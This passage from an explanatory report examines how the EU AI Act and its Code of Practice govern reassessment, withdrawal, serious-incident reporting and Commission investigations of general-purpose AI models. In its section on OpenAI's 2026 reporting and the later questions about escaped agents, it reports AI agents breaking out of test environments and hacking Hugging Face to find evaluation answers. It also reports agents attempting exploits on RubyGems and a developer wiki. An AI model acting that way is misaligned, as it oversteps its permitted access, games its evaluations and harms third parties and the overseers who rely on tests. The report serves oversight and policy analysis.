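Whether Model X may stay available during all this depends on whether its risks are still acceptable, which the provider decides first.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

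As of September 2026, the European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it follows the same reassessment procedure but must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list. Meta had announced its refusal by the time the first companies signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list is now shorter than the one at that time, when Euronews counted about 26 names. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

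A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act. Article 55(2), as reproduced on euaiact.com, requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. If the EU adopts a harmonised technical standard for these duties, following that will be another option. The European Commission expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their lifecycle, because the AI Office knows less about how it works.

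Signatories gain some predictability in return, because the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. If a non-signatory had made Model X, the five-day deadline and six-monthly update would apply only if it had adopted them itself. The Commission could act against a late reassessment only by showing that the delay breached Article 53 or 55, which set no fixed deadlines.

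### Whether providers update their reports

There appears to be no published evidence on how often or how promptly signatories update their Model Reports. Signatories send the reports to the AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code, and that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, but it gives no figures for updates.

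There is better evidence on safety frameworks, which many companies publish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found that companies revise them. Anthropic had published nine versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. It then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, revealed what had changed.

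For 64% of the material changes, that account did not show which commitment had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if a mention of the general type of commitment is enough. About 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the stricter measure, companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as material. An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and no human coded the material independently of Zhu. But the gap between weakenings and strengthenings is large, and it appeared in seven of the eight version pairs in which Zhu could compare them.

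The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why a framework changed, but the changelog doesn't have to list every changed commitment. Zhu argues that only such a list would let readers check a revision. The AI Office can compare versions itself, because signatories must give it every one, but outsiders often can't. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal.

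Even an up-to-date report may not describe the model that customers are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies. All nine offered dated or numbered model versions and seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek kept one model name in service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so it can't show what the AI Office might learn by asking the companies.

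### Who should choose the tests and triggers

Under the Code, the supervised company makes most of the choices. It picks the trigger points for light tests, defines the levels of risk, writes the conditions that would undermine its own Model Report and judges whether a change is material. A company that chooses insensitive tests will rarely have grounds to update anything, and the time limit for an update starts only when the company becomes aware of those grounds.

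*Silent Updates* criticises EU rules and similar frameworks for relying on terms such as "material" change without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or re-evaluate a model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code gives too little practical guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management. Companies' published frameworks give these concerns some support. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that leading companies' frameworks have become fuller but have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

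The argument against fixing the tests in advance is that nobody yet knows which ones will work. The European Commission's text describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. AISI's findings suggest that a standard token budget set in the Code in July 2025 could have been out of date by November. The rule that testers must match likely attackers doesn't need to be amended when attackers get better tools.

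This is a good argument against prescribing tests, but a weaker one against prescribing when to test. The Code already sets some deadlines, such as the six-monthly update, without prescribing which benchmark to run. Abraham and Bucknall propose standard triggers based on changes in capability, behaviour and system components. The AI Office could also set a maximum time for reassessing a model after a discovery like the one in the Model X example, without knowing in advance what the discovery will be.

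The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. But the European Commission can only invite signatories to sign an updated version. If stricter triggers for reassessment led some companies to withdraw, they would have only the Act's duties, which set no deadline for reassessing a model.

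## Deciding whether a model may stay available, and reporting serious incidents

After reassessing a model, a company must decide whether people may keep using it. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice sets a level of danger at which a model must come off the market. Under the Code, each company writes its own standard in its Safety and Security Framework, applies it to its models and sends its reasoning to the AI Office.

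### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The standard consists mainly of risk tiers, levels of danger that the company defines separately for each systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each tier must be measurable and depend on what the model can do. The company may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the likely harm. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

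Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must assess, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. For any other risk, the company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit it. The company must justify how its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. A model doesn't have to leave the market just because it reaches a higher tier, since the framework also describes the safeguards it would need at that tier. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

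When the company compares a model with its criteria, it has to leave a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may fail to bring out its full capabilities, and users may find a way round the safeguards. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company whose earlier estimates proved too low should leave a larger margin. The Code does not fix the size of the margin.

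Suppose that, under its provider's framework, Model X, the hypothetical hosted model from the previous section, reaches the dangerous tier for hacking if it completes 50% of the tasks in the provider's test. The provider keeps a margin of 10 percentage points, so it accepted the risk only up to a score of 40%. A score of 45% would have been below the tier but inside the margin, and the provider would have needed better safeguards or a new justification. Model X scored 55% on the light test on 1 July, so it has reached the tier.

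### What a company must do if the risk is unacceptable

A signatory commits to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not found them acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon won't, it must act before proceeding. Under the Code, it must "as necessary" keep the model off the market, restrict its supply (for example through licences or usage rules), withdraw it or recall it. The Code also requires new safeguards and a repeat assessment in every such case.

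"As necessary" lets a provider choose the mildest measure that works. Model X's provider could cap how many copies a customer can run at once, filter out hacking requests or allow access only to vetted security firms. If none of these made the risk acceptable, it would have to switch the model off.

Because the text refers to foreseeable risk, Model X's provider can't wait until its full tests finish on 29 July before acting. The light test already makes a bad result foreseeable. It is less clear whether the provider may keep serving customers while it builds a filter. It could argue that "proceeding" means releasing something new, but that argument seems weak to me because withdrawal and recall only make sense for a model already on the market.

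 The Code sets no number of days for any of this.

A company can't fully keep the commitment to recall an open-weight model, so its decision before release matters more. The Code requires safeguards suited to how the company distributes the model, such as withholding the weights at first.

### Is withdrawal a legal duty?

Providers' promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is voluntary. Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires them to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not mention these measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice.

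One could read the duty to mitigate as including withdrawal when nothing milder reduces the risk enough. But Article 93 lists mitigation and withdrawal separately among the measures the Commission may request, which suggests that lawmakers saw them as different. No court appears to have ruled on this.

A signatory that kept a model on sale after finding its risk unacceptable would not automatically break the law. But it could no longer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance on that point, as Article 55(2), as reproduced on euaiact.com, otherwise allows. The Commission could also use the company's own finding as evidence that it had left a systemic risk unmitigated. A company that never signed has not promised to withdraw a model, so only the duty to mitigate applies to it until the Commission intervenes.

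Companies' own safety policies can be looser than the Code. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

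The Code has no exception for competition, so Anthropic, as a signatory, has committed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its rivals do. The two documents would conflict only if Anthropic found a model's systemic risks unacceptable under criteria it writes itself.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

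The Act's definition of a serious incident covers AI systems, not models. It includes any incident or malfunction of a system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It also includes those that lead to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

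This wording suits Article 73, which sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, providers of these systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on that duty, but the draft expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose AI models.

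The European Commission's *Recital 115* page refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code's test is likewise whether the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because the harm came through another company's chatbot. The word "development" also supports the Commission's view that some incidents during testing count, although a recital can't bring in models that the Act's articles exclude.

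The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's four kinds of harm. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the Act defines a term, so a provider could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of those four harms. The AI Office could answer that the Code sets a specific deadline for such breaches, and that its recitals call for an interpretation focused on systemic risk.

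### Deadlines and reports

The reporting deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, depend on the harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
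| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Only "exceptional circumstances" excuse a late report. The Act itself has no such table, so the only deadline for a company that has not signed the Code is "without undue delay".

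The initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the available material on the model's involvement. The company must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can leave out information it doesn't yet have, but it must record what is missing.

Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an interim report at least every four weeks, with corrections and new findings. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It must add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed or was circumvented. It also covers related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

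An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

Because companies can only report incidents they know about, signatories must look for them in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and others how to report them. They must keep the records for at least five years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies need to collect information before anything goes wrong, because it is often scattered and easily lost by the time they learn of an incident.

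### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was an early test of these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get from its test environment onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the evaluation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

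OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office. The incident clearly resembles the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is harder to fit into the Act's four outcomes. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

Two other cases show how much the definition leaves open to interpretation. According to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

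In the other case, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard between May and July. Researchers counted 14,666 edits and found that some agents had tried to exploit flaws in the site. News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the case. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, speaking about the wiki, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report.

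Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. It also notes that the law isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be, so neither missing report proves a breach. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting of cases in which its models take unexpected actions, but the company still has to decide which cases are serious enough to report to the AI Office.

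### Near misses and unused capabilities

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Suppose an agent prepares an attack on a power company, and a filter stops the agent before it connects to anything. None of the harms in the table has occurred, so Article 55(1)(c) does not require a report. If the agent had broken into the company's network and then stopped, the break-in might have been a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the power had stayed on.

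A signatory must still take near misses such as the blocked attack into account when it identifies risks. If a near miss materially undermines the signatory's case for the model's safety, the signatory must update its Model Report, and the AI Office would learn of the near miss from that report. A company that hasn't signed the Code would have to assess and mitigate the risk under Article 55(1)(b), but would have no specific duty to tell the AI Office about the near miss.

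A dangerous capability that nobody has misused isn't a serious incident either. Model X scored 55%, but this capability has harmed no one, so the provider has nothing to report under Article 55(1)(c). The provider must still address the risk under Article 55(1)(b) and, as a signatory, update its Model Report.

In the Model X timeline, the AI Office may not receive the update until 20 August, 50 days after the discovery. If a criminal had used the same capability for a serious cyberattack, the provider would have had to report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. The authorities can therefore hear about a danger much later if the provider finds it before anyone gets hurt, which is when a warning would be most useful.

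### Can companies judge their own risk?

The obvious objection to this arrangement is that a company decides whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. The company sets the tiers, chooses the margin and interprets the results, and it loses money if it decides not to sell. It can also move a tier upwards when a model is about to reach it, if it justifies the change and records it in the changelog. Zhu found that most of the traced changes to safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, which supports the objection.

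The Code has some internal checks, but they rely on people who work for the company or sit on its board. A company can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility by, among other things, having a board committee oversee risk management and having an executive who doesn't run research or product development monitor it. The Code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, one of which is not retaliating against staff who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

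The AI Office can review the company's reasoning. The Model Report must contain the company's justification, the safety margins, all relevant test results and an account of how the company made its decision. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If this information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

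This review makes it risky for a company to ignore its own criteria, because the AI Office can compare the test results with the tiers. The AI Office would find it harder to challenge the tiers themselves, because neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk. It would have to show that the company's choice fell short of its duty to assess and mitigate risk.

The review also requires skilled staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, according to the Future of Life Institute copy. The AI Office can also review only what reaches it, and the RubyGems case came to light only because independent researchers exposed it.

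## How the Commission investigates a model

The AI Office can talk to a provider, demand documents and test the model itself without waiting for the provider to report a problem. The AI Act sets different conditions for each step.

### What can start an investigation

Article 89 of the Act lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the law, including whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. The office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

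Those companies, known as downstream providers, have a right to complain under Article 89(2). Mondaq lists technical documentation and the mitigation of systemic risk as possible subjects of a complaint. A complaint doesn't decide anything by itself, but it can give the AI Office the facts it needs to start asking questions. A downstream provider may be the first outsider to notice that an update has changed a model, because its product depends on how the model behaves. But it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

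The third starting point is a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page.

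The scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It needs the support of only a third of its members to ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse the request. The panel may therefore have to vote on an alert without the documents that would confirm or dispel its suspicion.

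### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider about the model before making a formal demand. Before an evaluation, the dialogue can cover the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other ways of reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can skip this step, and the Act does not expressly require the provider to take part.

A provider must answer a formal request for information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 has no standard deadline, so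 the Commission sets one for each request. A lawyer may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its content.

The AI Office has wider powers over the AI systems it supervises directly than over models. According to Mondaq, it can inspect a system provider's premises and interview people there. Articles 91 and 92 mention neither power for models. The difference may matter less for a company such as OpenAI, because the AI Office also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model, so it could probably inspect OpenAI's premises in a case about ChatGPT.

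### When the AI Office can test the model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board but doesn't need its consent.

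| Step | Condition | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | None | Nothing expressly required |
| Request for information | The request covers documents required by Articles 53 and 55, or other information necessary to assess compliance | Supply the information |
| Request for information prompted by the scientific panel | A third of the members support it, the panel needs the information for its tasks, and the AI Office agrees | Supply the information |
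| Evaluation of compliance | Information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and the AI Office has consulted the Board | Give access to the model |
| Evaluation of systemic risk | The model has systemic risk, and the AI Office has consulted the Board | Give access to the model |

The ground for an investigation affects how quickly the AI Office can act. Suppose it receives the updated Model Report for Model X on 20 August 2027 and doubts that the provider's new filter stops hacking requests. It could consult the Board and demand access straight away, because it would be investigating a systemic risk. If it only wanted to know whether the provider's documentation met the Act's requirements, it would first have to ask for information and find the answer insufficient.

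### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also demand to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access may include everything the provider's own employees can use, and more. But it must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could object to handing over its source code for a test that needs only an ordinary interface.

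Employee-level access could let testers see what the model itself can do, because staff may have a version without the filters that are applied for customers.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without such standards, a provider could prevent a test with a large token budget, like AISI's, by offering a slow connection. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

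The regulation lets the Commission decide case by case how its testers access a model's weights, so it could let them work on the provider's computers instead of requiring a copy. That would avoid creating another copy that someone could steal, but the testers would depend on equipment the provider controls.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that could track or record its access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. One reason is that a provider that could read the test questions might learn what the Commission suspects, or train the model to pass. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so a provider has grounds to argue that "to the extent necessary" allows it to keep its general security logs while deleting the record of the tests.

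### Choosing and challenging the experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It normally chooses them after an open call with published selection criteria, and it can use such a call to create a standing list for later appointments. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's procurement rules.

To judge whether experts are independent, the Commission looks at any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with AI providers. It also considers their earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts they have had over at least the previous 12 months with the provider under investigation or another provider. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security.

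A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, because the regulation only requires the Commission to take it into account. A strict ban would be hard to apply because the Code requires signatories to use outside testers, so many people with experience testing the most advanced models are likely to have worked for a provider. Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators even thinner than the AI Office's staff.

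The provider can challenge an expert by sending the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission can end the appointment on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, and even then it may keep the expert. The rule refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, but the right to make them is in paragraph 5, apparently a drafting error. Nothing in the article suspends an evaluation while the Commission considers a challenge, so a provider can't delay the evaluation by making one.

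The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose security measures lapse or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who describes himself as a representative of model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the letters must have gone out earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

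The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Boursorama quotes the post, which she published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, and reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

Boursorama counts more than 30 companies across all the requests, but Euractiv and Mondaq give that number only for the requests about copyright and training data. Those requests went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The safety questions probably went to fewer companies, since Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers it was already in close contact with. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

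The safety questions asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitor the use of a model after release. Judging whether providers reassess their released models would require answers to the monitoring question in particular.

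### Must a provider answer a "simple" request?

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The title has caused some confusion because the law has two kinds of request for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. According to Mondaq, a provider of such a system doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. The Commission has to make the request by formal decision to compel a reply.

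Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, doesn't make this distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for simple requests. A model provider therefore has to answer even if the Commission calls its letter a simple request. Virkkunen expressed the same view before the powers took effect, telling a member of the European Parliament that requests for information would become mandatory in August 2026.

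It is less clear when the Commission would fine a provider that doesn't reply to a request for information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request and could impose a fine only if the company ignored that too, but Mondaq treats ignoring a request as enough for a fine. Article 91 requires the request to warn about fines for bad answers but doesn't mention failing to reply, which may be why the Commission would send a second request. But a provider that ignores the first request has already broken its duty to answer.

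### Questions about escaped agents

In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The two American companies had already provided documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. That finding probably wouldn't have been enough for a compliance evaluation, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, and the companies provided these documents before any formal request.

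On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen, in her speech to the panel, referred to incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

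The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that these had gone out the previous Friday (6 November), according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* places them in October, citing unnamed sources. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it publicly and only days later.

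The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This limits what the Commission can learn by requesting information, because a provider can't hand over facts it never recorded. Access to the provider's infrastructure might reveal more, if traces of the agents' activity remain there.

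The second set of replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the small French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

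Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. The Commission could investigate further without opening them, because Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets it use its investigative powers beforehand. The companies could argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission might respond by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

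The Commission has moved at a moderate pace so far. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx, so the Commission took almost four months to send specific questions about it under its formal powers. It lacked those powers for the first three weeks, and it was in contact with OpenAI in the meantime. Christoph describes a similar pattern under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases within months of the duties taking effect, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year.

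### Staff and technical capacity

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports these figures from a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen. The safety unit had less than half of the 100 staff that the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter had called for.

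The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That number isn't directly comparable with the safety unit's staff, since other parts of the AI Office also supervise models, for example on copyright. But the office also has other work, including supervising the AI systems of companies that build their own models. It would have to grow considerably to reach Pour Demain's figure.

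Checking what companies report could take a lot of work. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs. A unit of about 40 people couldn't repeat such a review for every major provider. It would have to examine samples, search the records with software, or trust each provider's count.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain similarly argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance about computing power and test results. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has taken a step in this direction by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

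Little is publicly known about the secure test environments where the AI Office would run its own evaluations. The Office may not need a large computing centre, because it can demand access to a provider's hosting infrastructure and set minimum speeds. It would still need people who can design tests the provider hasn't prepared for.

Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much the EU depended on developers' cooperation before August 2026. After revelations about the model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such systems. By the time Virkkunen replied, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model. Because the offer was voluntary, Anthropic could decide who tested the model, when and on what terms.

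The Commission can now demand access, but it could face a similar problem again if a developer supplies a model only to selected customers outside the EU. The developer could argue that the model isn't on the EU market, so Article 92 doesn't apply. The Commission might have to win that argument before it could test the model.

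## How the Commission can order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to change a general-purpose model, limit its supply or take it off the EU market. The Commission doesn't need a court's permission. But the article is only three paragraphs long and leaves open several questions that could decide whether such a request survives a legal challenge.

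### The measures in Article 93

The Commission can request the following measures "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's text of the article as consolidated on 27 July 2026:

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
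- (c) restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

Point (a) concerns the general duties of providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping documentation up to date and having a copyright policy. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The Commission might typically request that a provider correct the information it gives to companies that build on its model.

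Under point (b), the Commission, or experts acting for it, must have evaluated the model. Suspicions based only on press reports or the provider's own paperwork would not be enough. The Act doesn't define "serious" or "substantiated", but they probably mean that the possible harm must be grave and the test results must support the concern.

Point (c) has no condition of its own, and it isn't limited to models with systemic risk.

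### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) expects the Office will normally do so, but the Act doesn't require it.

In the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate that risk. The Commission may make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, the provider of Model X, the hypothetical hosted model, might offer to let only vetted security firms use it for hacking tasks.

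A provider that offers commitments can design a measure it finds acceptable, and the Commission can get a binding result without having to prove "serious and substantiated concern", because the paragraph on commitments doesn't mention an evaluation. The procedure covers only commitments to mitigate systemic risk, so a provider in a dispute about its copyright policy can't use it.

The consequences are less clear if the provider breaks a commitment. The Commission can reopen fine proceedings that it had closed. But Article 101, which governs fines, refers to a failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and the provider offers a commitment, so breaking one may not be covered. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the offer into an obligation, or that the broken commitment shows a failure to mitigate the risk under Article 55.

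### Is a "request" an order?

A provider that wanted to ignore a request under Article 93 would first point to the word "request". The article doesn't oblige the provider to do what the Commission requests, whereas under Article 91 a provider "shall supply" the information requested. Article 93 also mentions a decision only for commitments. On this reading, the provider can weigh the Commission's request against its own view of the risk.

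A provider would struggle to argue that a request under Article 93 is optional, because Article 101(1)(c) lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the requested measure. Such a fine would make no sense if the provider were free to decline. Cornelißen's summary of the Commission's powers accordingly describes Article 93 as a power to order measures.

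A request probably creates a legal obligation, but one that the Commission can enforce only with a fine. The provider has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Strictly speaking, the Commission can't do so itself, although its spokesman, Regnier, said in September 2026 that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Article 93 also gives the Commission no power over the cloud companies that host the model or the businesses that have built it into their products.

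Whether a request is binding also affects when a provider can go to court. The EU courts review measures that have binding legal effects, so a provider can challenge a binding request straight away. If the request isn't binding, the provider may have to refuse it, wait for a fine and challenge the fine. A provider that wants an early ruling therefore has a reason to argue that the request is binding.

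### Why the compliance power leaves out Article 55

The Commission can request compliance only with Articles 53 and 54, although the main duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55.

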